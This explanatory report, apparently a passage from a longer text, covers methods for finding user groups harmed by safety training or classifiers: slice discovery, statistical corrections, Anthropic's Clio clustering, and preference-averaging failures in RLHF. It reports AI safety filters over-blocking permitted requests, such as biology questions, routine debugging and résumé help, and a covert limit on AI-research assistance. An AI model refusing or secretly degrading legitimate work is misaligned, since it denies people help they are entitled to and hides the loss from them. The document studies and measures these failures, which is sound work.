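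SemSlicer can gather only groups that are recognizable from the text. It could find questions about morphine doses, but it couldn't pick out nurses who word their questions like everyone else.

### Asking a person about a few examples

Some groups are easier to recognize than to describe. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, propose having a person label a small number of well-chosen examples. The procedure is a loop:

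1. A person marks a few examples as inside or outside the group.
2. The program trains a small classifier on those labels.
3. The program finds the unlabeled example about which the classifier is least certain.
4. The person labels that example, and the program returns to step 2 until it has used its budget of labels.

Labeling an example that the classifier gives a 50% chance of belonging to the group helps show where the group ends, but labeling one already at 99% adds little.

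The researchers tested the loop on a public dataset of online comments, some of them toxic, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B to represent each comment. One group, "disagree", came from labels for reactions to the comments. With 250 of the 12,504 available labels, a small neural network could tell whether a comment belonged to this group with 85.8% accuracy. A simpler classifier accurately identified identity groups such as "female" and "christian" after a few hundred labels, but made little progress on "disagree" or "sad" with fewer than 1,000. The researchers think identity groups are easier because their comments share telltale words.

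Accuracy can be misleading when a group is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts belong to a group, and a classifier selects 80 of them along with 300 prompts from outside the group. It classifies 9,680 prompts correctly, an accuracy of 96.8%, but only 21% of the prompts it selected belong to the group. A classifier that always answered "no" would score 99%. The paper doesn't report how common the "disagree" comments were, so it is unclear how much better 85.8% is than the accuracy of always giving the same answer. That figure is also the best test result among several setups and numbers of labels, so it is probably slightly too high.

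As in Domino's tests, the researchers already knew the groups, and they used the dataset's labels in place of a person's answers. A developer would still need a search to find the first examples.

Nobody has tried SemSlicer or the labeling loop on losses from safety training. Adapting them should be simple because a developer can use either one to select prompts without looking at the scores, then compute D(S) on those prompts.

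### False alarms among many groups

Even with a complete group, a loss can appear by chance. A statistical test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a loss at least this large if the group were unharmed. Researchers commonly treat a p-value below 5% as significant, so the test will wrongly flag about one unharmed group in 20. A developer who tests 500 unharmed groups should expect about 25 false alarms.

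A well-known example is ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in more than 17,000 heart attack patients. Within a month, 9.4% of the patients on aspirin had died, compared with 11.8% of those on a placebo. *Current misconception 3* describes how splitting the patients by astrological sign made aspirin seem useless for Libras and Geminis (150 deaths on aspirin, 147 on the placebo) but seem to halve the death rate for Capricorns. Nobody believes that birth signs affect how aspirin works, but a chance result for "nurses" or "people who write in fragments" would be much easier to believe.

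The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 500 clusters, each would need a p-value below 0.0001. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real losses.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the share of flagged groups that are false alarms. The developer ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit:

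limit for rank k = k × accepted false discovery rate / number of tests.

The developer finds the last p-value on the list that is within its limit, then flags that group and every group above it. Suppose a search proposes 20 groups and the developer accepts a false discovery rate of 10%:

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
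| 5 | 0.040 | 0.025 |

If the other 15 p-values are all above 0.1, the procedure flags the first three groups. Testing each group at the 5% level without a correction would flag five, and Bonferroni's method would flag one.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, argue for limiting the false discovery rate because a false alarm usually does less harm than wrongly declaring a system fair. They tested their method on COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Using data on 6,781 people, they checked 58 groups defined by race, gender and age, and limited the false discovery rate to 10%. They flagged a group only if the evidence showed that its rate of wrong "high-risk" labels was more than 5 percentage points above average.

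Automated searches can be very unreliable without these steps. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested existing methods in which a language model proposes patterns in another model's behavior. Between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. They then used half of each method's queries to propose patterns, tested those patterns with an equal number of new queries, and corrected for the number of tests. This brought the false discovery rate close to their 10% target, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average. Part of that loss may have come from the search having only half as many queries.

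A developer who keeps adding prompts until the p-value drops below 5% will also get extra false alarms. Madras and colleagues avoid this with e-values, measures of evidence that a developer can multiply together as new results arrive. Their method, DISCO, stops testing a pattern once the evidence is strong enough or the pattern's share of queries runs out. It then corrects for the number of patterns it tested rather than a maximum chosen in advance. DISCO found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same target.

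### Why the worst-looking group looks too bad

The largest measured loss among many groups tends to overstate that group's real loss, because chance has usually made the loss look bigger. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose safety training harmed none of 500 clusters, and 90% of the answers in each are acceptable both before and after. If the developer tests each model on 200 different prompts per cluster, the measured change has a standard error of √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1/200), or 3 points. The worst of the 500 clusters will appear to drop by about 9 points on average.

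Testing that cluster on a confirmation set removes the exaggeration, because the new prompts played no part in choosing it. It also reduces the number of tests, since only the groups the search proposes need one. Pope and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained to reason, and used one set of prompts to propose 50 descriptions of how the models' answers differed. Only about half passed the test on prompts kept out of the search.

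Splitting the data leaves less for each step. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes a partial remedy: swap the two halves, repeat the analysis and average the results. This is awkward for discovered groups because each half may produce different ones. A developer can also use all the data and estimate how much the selection exaggerated the result. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) presents such a correction for medical trials, but it removes most, not all, of the exaggeration. A chat service receives new prompts every day, so its developer can usually collect a fresh confirmation set.

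The confirmation set should contain different users as well as different prompts, so that near-copies of one person's requests don't end up in both sets. Even a confirmation set built this way can't correct for a biased AI judge.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose safety training reduces the share of acceptable answers for a group from 90% to 80%. If the developer tests each model on separate prompts, the number needed per model is

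n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2] / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196,

or about 200. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of this size. The test will still miss one such loss in five, so a group that fails it may nevertheless have lost out. Smaller losses take many more prompts. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take about 680 per model.

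If the group sends 1% of all prompts, the developer has to sample about 20,000 prompts to find 200 from the group, or about 40,000 if each model needs its own set. The developer also has to recognize which prompts belong to the group. At SemSlicer's 2024 prices, labeling 20,000 texts of similar length would cost about $6.

### Scoring both models on the same prompts

Giving both models the same prompts avoids the doubling and usually makes the test more sensitive. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends McNemar's test, which statisticians have used since 1947 for before-and-after comparisons. The test uses only the prompts on which one model succeeds and the other fails. If the change did no harm overall, those prompts should be as likely to go from success to failure as from failure to success.

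Suppose both models answer 200 prompts from a group. On 24 of them only the old model gives an acceptable answer, and on 4 only the new one does. The test's p-value is the probability of getting at least 24 heads in 28 fair coin tosses, which is about 9 in 100,000. That would be significant even with a Bonferroni correction for 500 clusters.

The number of prompts needed now depends on how often the two models' results differ. If d is that share, then for a loss of 10 points,

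n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − 0.1²)]² / 0.1².

Medical researchers use the same formula to compare two tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. The table applies it to a fall from 90% to 80%:

| Good before, bad after | Bad before, good after | Prompts needed | Prompts to sample if the group sends 1% |
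|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 76 | 7,600 |
| 12% | 2% | 107 | 10,700 |
| 18% | 8% | 201 | 20,100 |

In the last row, the two models' results are unrelated, so using the same prompts for both does not make the test more sensitive. The results of a safety-tuned model and its reference model will usually agree much more.

Kübler and colleagues developed their version to check whether making a model cheaper to run had damaged it. In their typical example, both models are right half the time and their results differ on 10% of the questions. Treating the two scores as unrelated would then overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. By combining several benchmarks, they could detect losses as small as 0.3 points. They also recommend saving money by dropping questions on which the models are unlikely to differ. But the remaining questions can't be used to measure how large the loss is for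 ordinary users, so a developer who wants D(S) needs the full sample.

Testing more groups requires more prompts, but the number of prompts grows much more slowly than the number of groups. In the middle row of the table, Bonferroni's correction raises it from 107 for one group to about 205 for 20 groups and about 310 for 500. Poor labeling can matter just as much. If only half the selected prompts belong to the group, and the rest show no loss on average, the measured loss shrinks from 10 points to 5. Detecting it could take about 280 selected prompts, even for a single group.

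When a group is too rare to supply enough prompts, the developer can have each model answer each prompt several times and average the scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with 198 questions, where averaging ten answers per question instead of using one would reduce the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repeating answers eventually stops helping, because it doesn't show how the models would handle other questions from the same group.

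Miller also warns against treating related questions as independent. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times larger once Miller took the shared passages into account. Prompts from the same user are related in a similar way, so 200 prompts from five nurses provide much less evidence about nurses in general than 200 prompts from 200 nurses.

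## Wrongly flagged conversations at Anthropic

Many chat services run safety classifiers, separate models that flag or block conversations, in addition to training the chat model itself. Wrong flags come from these classifiers, not from safety fine-tuning of the chat model. The developer still faces the same search problem, because a classifier may make most of its mistakes on a few kinds of conversation that nobody has listed.

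Anthropic has published details of two cases. In 2024 it grouped conversations automatically and looked for groups that were flagged more often than they should have been. In 2026 it released a model with filters that it knew would catch many harmless requests, and users then complained about specific harmless requests that were caught.

### How Clio groups conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study what people use Claude for without staff reading their conversations. A small model summarizes each conversation by answering a set question, such as what task the user wanted done. Clio turns each summary into an embedding and groups similar ones with k-means. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster, writes a title for each cluster, and arranges the clusters under broader headings. An analyst can start with a few dozen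 headings and work down to thousands of narrow clusters.

In one example from a public dataset, a user pasted in a quiz question about the American colonists' disputes with England. Clio summarized this as a request to answer multiple-choice questions about the colonies. It then grouped the conversation with other multiple-choice questions on history and politics, then under multiple-choice questions in general, and finally under academic writing and research. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations this way would cost about $49, including $45 for the summaries.

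Domino and the study of network defenders embedded the inputs themselves, whereas Clio embeds summaries, so the question the small model answers determines which conversations are grouped together. Tamkin and colleagues give the user's prompting style as an alternative to topic. Asking about style might group people who type in short fragments, even though a search by topic would scatter them. But a summary leaves out whatever the question didn't ask about, and no later step can recover it.

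To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, and at least 92% in every language. On a second set about harmful subjects, it got 84% right. Subjects in the first set averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each, so the test shows that Clio can recover broad topics, but it doesn't show whether Clio can find a small group within one.

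People also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Most errors were in summaries of long conversations on several topics, which left out some requests and tended to keep the most harmful one. If a nurse asked nine routine questions and one about lethal doses, the conversation might therefore end up in a cluster about lethal doses.

### Many flags and little concern

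To look for wrong flags, Tamkin and colleagues randomly sampled conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each one for concern, from 1 (least likely to involve anything harmful) to 5 (most likely). The researchers then compared each cluster's average concern rating with the share of its conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged. The figures in this example are invented.

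| Cluster | Flagged | Average concern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner recipes | 0% | 1.1 | Correctly left alone |
| Help with cover letters | 15% | 1.3 | Wrong flags |
| Fake bank websites | 70% | 4.6 | Correct flags |
| Threats in a rare language | 3% | 4.2 | Missed harm |

The two numbers had a correlation of 0.71 across the real clusters, so they mostly rose and fell together. The clusters where they didn't were the ones worth examining.

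The classifiers often flagged several harmless groups. One was people who wanted help with résumés and job applications. The researchers suspect that the personal details in a résumé made these conversations look like attempts to track or target somebody, which Anthropic forbids. Another was programmers with questions close to security or networking, much like the network defenders whose requests models refused. The classifiers also flagged Dungeons & Dragons players who typed in their characters' combat statistics, which are full of attacks, weapons and damage. They flagged a cluster of conversations about choosing profile pictures as well.

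The comparison also showed that the classifiers missed some conversations they should have flagged. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

Tamkin and colleagues also describe the shortcut of clustering only the flagged conversations and looking for clusters with low concern ratings. Flags are uncommon, so this leaves far fewer conversations to sort. But it doesn't show how often the classifier flags a group's conversations. A cluster of 500 flagged résumé conversations could be half of all résumé conversations or one in a thousand. The developer has to gather the unflagged ones as well to find the rate, just as they have to test the whole group after searching for falling scores.

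A flag doesn't always harm the user, because Anthropic used its classifiers to monitor traffic as well as to block some conversations. Tamkin and colleagues don't say how many job seekers lost an answer.

Clio could also help compare a model before and after safety training. Its interface already lets an analyst color the clusters by the share of refusals. A developer could run the reference and tuned models on the same prompts and color the clusters by D(S), although Tamkin and colleagues did not try this.

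### When the rating is wrong too

Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's concern ratings as correct when deciding which flags were wrong. They had compared these ratings with human ones on 200 conversations and found a rank correlation of 0.84. That is strong agreement, but half of those conversations came from the ones the classifiers had flagged. A sample with so many suspicious conversations probably varies more in concern level than ordinary traffic, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The sample also provides little evidence about any small group. If nurses' questions make up 1% of traffic, only about one would appear among the 100 conversations chosen at random.

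A rank correlation measures whether two raters put conversations in the same order, so it would stay the same if Claude rated every conversation one point too high. A uniform error like this matters less here because the search also looks for clusters that stand out from the rest.

Shared mistakes are a bigger problem. If the classifier wrongly flags questions about morphine doses and Claude also rates them as concerning, the cluster will score high on both measures and look correctly flagged, because the comparison can find only groups on which the two models disagree. Anthropic built both models, so they may well make some of the same mistakes. A developer could check for this by having people with relevant knowledge, such as a pharmacist for the dose questions, read a sample from clusters where both scores are high.

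### How privacy rules can hide small groups

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The small model leaves personal details out of each summary. Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts. The larger model leaves private information out of each remaining cluster's description, and a last check removes any cluster whose description still contains any. Anthropic's definition of private information covers both individuals and small groups, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees.

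These rules can remove the groups that a developer is looking for. If hospice nurses sent 0.02% of conversations and Clio required at least 50 accounts per cluster (both numbers are invented), a run on 100,000 conversations would include about 20 from nurses, so even a perfect cluster of them would be removed. The developer would need at least 250,000 conversations to see it, which would cost about $122.

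Lowering the threshold might not be enough. Anthropic's cost estimate is based on about 100 conversations per cluster, so the 20 from nurses would probably share a cluster with 80 others. If the classifier flagged 75% of the nurses' conversations and 1% of the other 80, the cluster's flag rate would be about 16%. An analyst might notice that rate, but the cluster's title would describe the other 80 conversations.

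When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the last check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results to individual accounts. It does this mainly to find people who break its rules. In one case, Clio revealed a network of accounts producing search engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. The same access lets staff see small groups of wrongly flagged users. Those users lose some privacy, and the staff who see their conversations can ban accounts, though Anthropic does not ban anyone automatically based on a cluster.

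Even in safety work, Clio can find only patterns that recur across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove a pattern is absent, so a run that finds no wrongly flagged group is weak evidence that there isn't one.

### The filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The company said the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

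Most requests about biology and chemistry went to the older model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later said that the company launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked". The average could still be low because biology is a small part of what people ask about. If every biology session involved a fallback, an average of 5% would mean only that biology sessions made up no more than 5% of the total. The average limits how large the worst-affected group can be, but it doesn't measure how badly the filters affect that group.

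Anthropic knew in advance that biology users would lose out, and said so. It also expected some security work to suffer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that asking "What is protein?" made the filters switch models the day after the launch, though the same question soon got a normal answer. According to The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* (2026), users complained that harmless requests set off the filters and that some sessions stopped partway through a task.

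Stopping partway is a different kind of loss from getting a weaker answer. A weaker explanation of protein is still an explanation, but a program that fails halfway through a long job may have to start again.

### Limits that users couldn't see

The loudest complaints were about a different restriction. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported for Fortune that the company had deliberately made Fable 5 less helpful with advanced AI development, without telling users. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers found out from a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, a document on its abilities and risks. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead work on AI for science at Anthropic, argued that the limits would also hurt people developing AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

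Anthropic apologized the next day and made the restriction visible. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, it said it had hidden the restriction because people can test a visible filter to find its limits, so a visible filter has to be more robust and takes longer to build. A hidden filter, it said, could be narrower, with very few wrong flags. Anthropic told Goldman that making the restriction visible might cause more wrong flags.

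The visible version may therefore affect more harmless requests, but the people who send them can tell that something happened and report it. With the hidden version, a researcher who got a poor answer could not have told a deliberate limit from an ordinary mistake.

Even visible fallbacks were easy to overlook in automated work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done a task.

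### More flags for programmers in July

Three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic suspended it because of US export controls, which the government had imposed after learning of a weakness in the model's safeguards. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the model returned on July 1 with a new security classifier. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

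The post also explains why many wrong flags are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous. It calls this zone the safety margin. With a wider margin, the classifiers miss fewer dangerous requests but block more harmless ones. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

One independent test suggests that the July change had a large effect on debugging. According to the blog Rentier Digital, the benchmark project BridgeMind repeated its coding tests the day after the model returned, and the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Fable 5 completed only three of 12 TypeScript debugging tasks. Opus 4.8 took over the other nine, and the benchmark scored those as zero.

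The drop in the score mainly reflects how often the model switched, and it exaggerates what programmers lost, since Opus 4.8 may have fixed some of the nine bugs. Twelve tasks is also a very small sample. Even if the tasks were typical of programmers' requests, nine in 12 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

### What the August revision changed

In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. To do so, it rewrote the rules that separate permitted requests from blocked ones, described harmless uses in more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

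Most of the benefit goes to people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means or how a cell works, and to healthcare workers with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an older model, now Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85% is an average, so it can hide a group that still gets many fallbacks. A student may hardly ever see one now, while a toxicologist sees about as many as before. The first classifier also seems to have been broad. If the tests resembled real use, Anthropic was willing two months later to let Fable 5 answer roughly 85 of every 100 biology requests that the classifier had blocked.

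The company has since introduced a program that gives approved life scientists looser filters, much like its arrangement for security professionals.

### Measuring the loss from a filter

It is easier to measure the effect of a filter than the effect of safety training, because the developer can switch the filter off. Anthropic has a nearly ideal reference model in Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the filters removed. Unless a filter steps in, both should give equally good answers on average. The change in quality for a group S is then

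D(S) = share of the group's prompts that the filter flags × average change in quality on those prompts.

A group's loss depends on both how often the filter flags its requests and how much worse the older model answers the flagged ones. If a filter flags 95% of biology students' questions and the older model's answers score 0.4 points lower on a scale of 1 to 10, the students' D(S) is −0.38. If the filter flags only 20% of programmers' requests but the older model's answers to those score 2 points lower, the programmers' D(S) is −0.40, a slightly larger loss from a flag rate about a fifth as high. These figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible because Anthropic reports that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task.

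A single flag can also affect later answers. In the Claude apps, a flagged conversation stays with the older model until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. If the flagged request is still in the conversation, it may set off the filter again. The developer should therefore compare whole conversations, not only the flagged messages.

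Whether biology users lost anything at the launch depends on the reference model. They clearly did compared with Mythos 5. But compared with Opus 4.8, the best generally available Claude model until then, they got much the same answers as before, while everyone else got better ones. Similarly, the dialect writers in the earlier example were no worse off after safety training but fell behind other users. Programmers in July, by contrast, had already used Fable 5 with fewer interruptions for three days in June.

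### Why Anthropic accepted the cost

Anthropic argues that misuse of a model as capable as Fable 5 could be catastrophic in biology. According to its own assessments, the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. Harmful and beneficial requests can also look alike. To make a live vaccine, for example, researchers have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

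This explains why the company blocks requests about virology, but it blocked basic biology questions for a different reason. A very broad classifier was ready sooner than a precise one, and waiting for the precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everybody, including people who never ask about biology. The company later allowed the basic questions without changing its view of the danger.

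That is a reasonable trade if the delay would have hurt other users more than the fallbacks hurt biology users. Opus 4.8 was a good substitute for simple questions, which supports Anthropic's decision. The case is weaker for researchers whose long and difficult projects would have gained the most from Fable 5, and who are still waiting for general access. Anthropic has not published estimates of either harm. Someone who thinks the risk of a biological attack is large will accept almost any number of wrong flags, so the disagreement is mostly about how large that risk is and how much of it a broad filter removes.

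### Clustering and complaints compared

Anthropic could expect biology users to be affected because it chose to restrict their subject. Complaints showed which ordinary questions the restriction caught. The job seekers and Dungeons & Dragons players are better examples of discovering a hidden group, because nobody would have predicted that a filter meant for dangerous content might affect them.

Clustering can find people who don't know that a classifier has flagged them. It also covers those who never write to the company, which avoids much of the bias in user feedback. But it needs enough conversations of the same kind and a second opinion on each one, and errors in those opinions make the results less reliable.

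Complaints can work for much smaller groups if the members are well connected. The hidden limits affected about three requests in 10,000, so a Clio run on 100,000 conversations might have included only about 30 such requests, possibly spread over several clusters. AI researchers got the policy changed within two days, but they could read a system card and had large audiences, which is unlikely to be true of hospice nurses.

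Users who complain also know what they were trying to do. The developer still has to decide whether the filter was right, since a user with a harmless purpose can send a request that would be dangerous from someone else. Sometimes the user can't tell what caused the flag, because the filters on the Fable models check files, search results and saved memory as well as the user's messages. Anthropic warns that text the user never typed can trigger a block.

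Anthropic keeps all conversations with Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to find and reduce wrong flags, and asks users to report blocks that seem mistaken. A developer could take one reported conversation, gather similar ones from the stored traffic, whether flagged or not, and calculate how often the filter stops them. For example, one report of a blocked conversation about a toxicology class could lead to an estimate of how often the filter blocks everyone who asks similar questions, including people who gave up without reporting anything.

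## Finding hidden groups among the people who rate answers

Most of the searches described so far begin once a model or filter exists, but a developer can also look for groups earlier, among the people whose choices train the reward model. If some of these raters consistently want different answers from the rest, training on everyone's choices together will probably serve them worse. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to sort raters into groups without labels and then train the chat model for whichever group is worst off. They tested it on differences in taste, such as preferring simple or technical answers, not on safety training.

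### One score for two kinds of rater

Suppose 100 people compare short and long answers to the same questions. Ninety always choose the short answer and ten always choose the long one. A standard reward model's training data doesn't include who made each choice, so the model can learn only that short answers win 90% of the time. To predict that rate, it scores short answers ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points, higher than long ones.

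Training the chat model on these scores can magnify the majority's advantage. If the starting model writes short and long answers equally often, the odds that the ideal trained model writes a short one are

odds = exp(score gap / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β = 1, the odds are 9 to 1. With β = 0.1, they are about 3.5 billion to 1, and the ten people who like long answers never get one.

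The choices also don't show how much each person cares. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that standard training ranks answers by how often they beat the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers are too well off to need the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so they prefer answers about other things. As a result, the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

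In an invented example, mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 point less useful to 80% of customers and 20 points more useful to the other 20%. Average usefulness rises by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, but the answer that mentions the grant loses the vote 80 to 20. Standard training can even favor an answer that no group strongly prefers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where DPO favors medium-length summaries, although one group loves long ones, another loves short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones.

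### The alignment gap

Chakraborty and colleagues measure what a group loses by sharing a model with everyone else:

alignment gap = group's reward from its own best model − group's reward from the shared model.

The group's own reward model supplies both figures, and each includes the penalty for drifting.

The gap tends to be larger for small groups because the shared reward model learns a weighted average of everyone's preferences, in which a small group has little weight. It also grows as the group's preferences move away from everyone else's. With two groups, the distance between the average and one group's preferences is (1 − the group's share) × the difference between the groups:

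| Group's share of raters | Group chooses short | Others choose short | Average | Distance from the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 100% | 90% | 90 points |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 60% | 60 points |
| 10% | 60% | 100% | 96% | 36 points |

Chakraborty and colleagues proved that the alignment gap has a minimum size that rises in the same two ways. The last step of their proof drops a square, so their published minimum is too high, but the corrected minimum still rises.

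The alignment gap compares the shared model with an ideal one, whereas D(S) compares it with a reference model. If a group's average reward was 3 before training and 5 afterwards, and its own best model would give it 8, the gap is 3 even though the group gained 2 points. To look for losses from safety training, a developer could score the reference and tuned models' answers with each group's reward model and subtract, but this extension is untested.

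### Sorting raters without labels

To find the groups, Chakraborty and colleagues use a form of expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting a model when the data doesn't record who belongs to which group:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. For each rater, multiply together the probabilities that a reward model gives to all of that person's choices. Put the person in the group whose model gives the highest product.
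3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the people in its group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.

Domino's mixture model alternates in much the same way, but it groups examples instead of people. To group people, the only personal information the developer needs is an account number that links each person's choices.

Sorting raters into groups works only if each rater makes several choices. Suppose one group's reward model gives each of a rater's choices a probability of 0.7 and the other group's model gives it 0.4. After one choice, the rater's choices are 1.75 times as likely under the first model as under the second. After five choices they are about 16 times as likely, and after ten about 270 times.

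### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training may treat groups unevenly even when the developer knows what the groups are. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on the values of known groups in Singapore. Average accuracy rose, but some measures of disparity between groups got worse.

The MaxMin rule is designed to reduce the disparity. In each round of training, the developer scores the chat model's answers with every group's reward model, finds the group with the lowest average reward, and updates the chat model to raise it.

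In the example of short and long answers, suppose people get a reward of 1 for the length they like and 0 for the other. The rule would make the model write each length half the time, so everyone would average 0.5. A model that wrote only short answers would average 0.9 across all 100 people. The majority loses less under the rule if another kind of answer suits both groups. For example, if everyone got a reward of 0.8 from a short summary followed by the details, the model would learn to write that.

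The rule also depends on comparing different groups' scores, which may not be on the same scale. Adding 5 points to every score from one group's reward model can change which group looks worst off, even though the model's predictions stay the same because they depend only on the gaps between scores. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of the groups' rewards avoids this problem. They favor the plain average, which can still leave a small group badly served.

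### Experiments with simulated raters

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted concise ones. Ordinary training produced positive but wordy reviews, while the MaxMin rule produced reviews that were both positive and concise.

The larger tests used Tülu 2 7B, with GPT-4 playing the raters. In one test, the majority wanted answers that an elementary school student could understand, and the minority wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on different mixes of the two and measured how often it predicted each group's choices:

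| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Average over all raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

The last column weights each group's accuracy by the group's size. The paper instead reports the unweighted mean of the two groups' accuracies, which falls to 56.8% at 10:1. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would see almost the same result at 10:1 as at 1:1, even though the minority's accuracy had dropped from 70% to below the 50% expected from guessing.

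For the sorting test, the researchers mixed 30 raters from each of two groups and told the method to look for two groups. It sorted everyone correctly by the fourth round. The test was easy because the groups were the same size and GPT-4 followed a one-sentence description of what each group wanted.

A reward model's bias doesn't always reach the chat model, as Starling's country rankings showed, so the win rates of the finished chat models are better evidence. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by the smaller group's wishes, preferred each trained model's answers to the original Tülu 2's:

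| What the group wanted | Shared reward, 10:1 | Shared reward, 1:1 | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level answers | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Very informative answers | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Unfriendly answers | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

The other group's win rate also rose slightly in all three tests. But MaxMin apparently used equal numbers of raters from each group, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 column, where the gains are 2 to 8 points. Gains of that size could be due to chance with only 50 test prompts. Nearly two-thirds of the average improvement over the 10:1 model came from balancing the raters, which a developer can do only after finding the groups.

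### How many groups, and how small

The researchers set the number of groups to two, which they knew was correct. In real data nobody knows the number, and setting it too low will merge a small group into a larger one.

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. They tried grouping the raters into between two and six clusters and chose the number that gave the best separation. This was three, the correct number, but the clusters only partly matched the true groups, scoring 0.443 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

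Training a separate reward model for each cluster reduced the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. Overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, but the shared model was a weak baseline because it had done worse than guessing. Gopinadh and colleagues did not train a chat model with these rewards. They also call two of the three groups minorities, although they assigned 20 raters to each group.

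Small groups are a problem even when the developer knows who belongs to them. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film review experiment with different group sizes. MaxMin served the minority about as well as the majority only once the minority made up about 20% of the raters, the share in the original experiment. A smaller group supplies too few choices to train its own reward model well.

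Mukherjee and colleagues propose using everyone's choices to learn the traits that all groups share, and each group's own choices only to learn how much weight it gives each trait. This raised win rates by up to 20% compared with MaxMin. It should help most when a small group mostly agrees with everyone else, and least when the group wants something that can't be learned from other groups' choices.

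### What anonymous choices can't show

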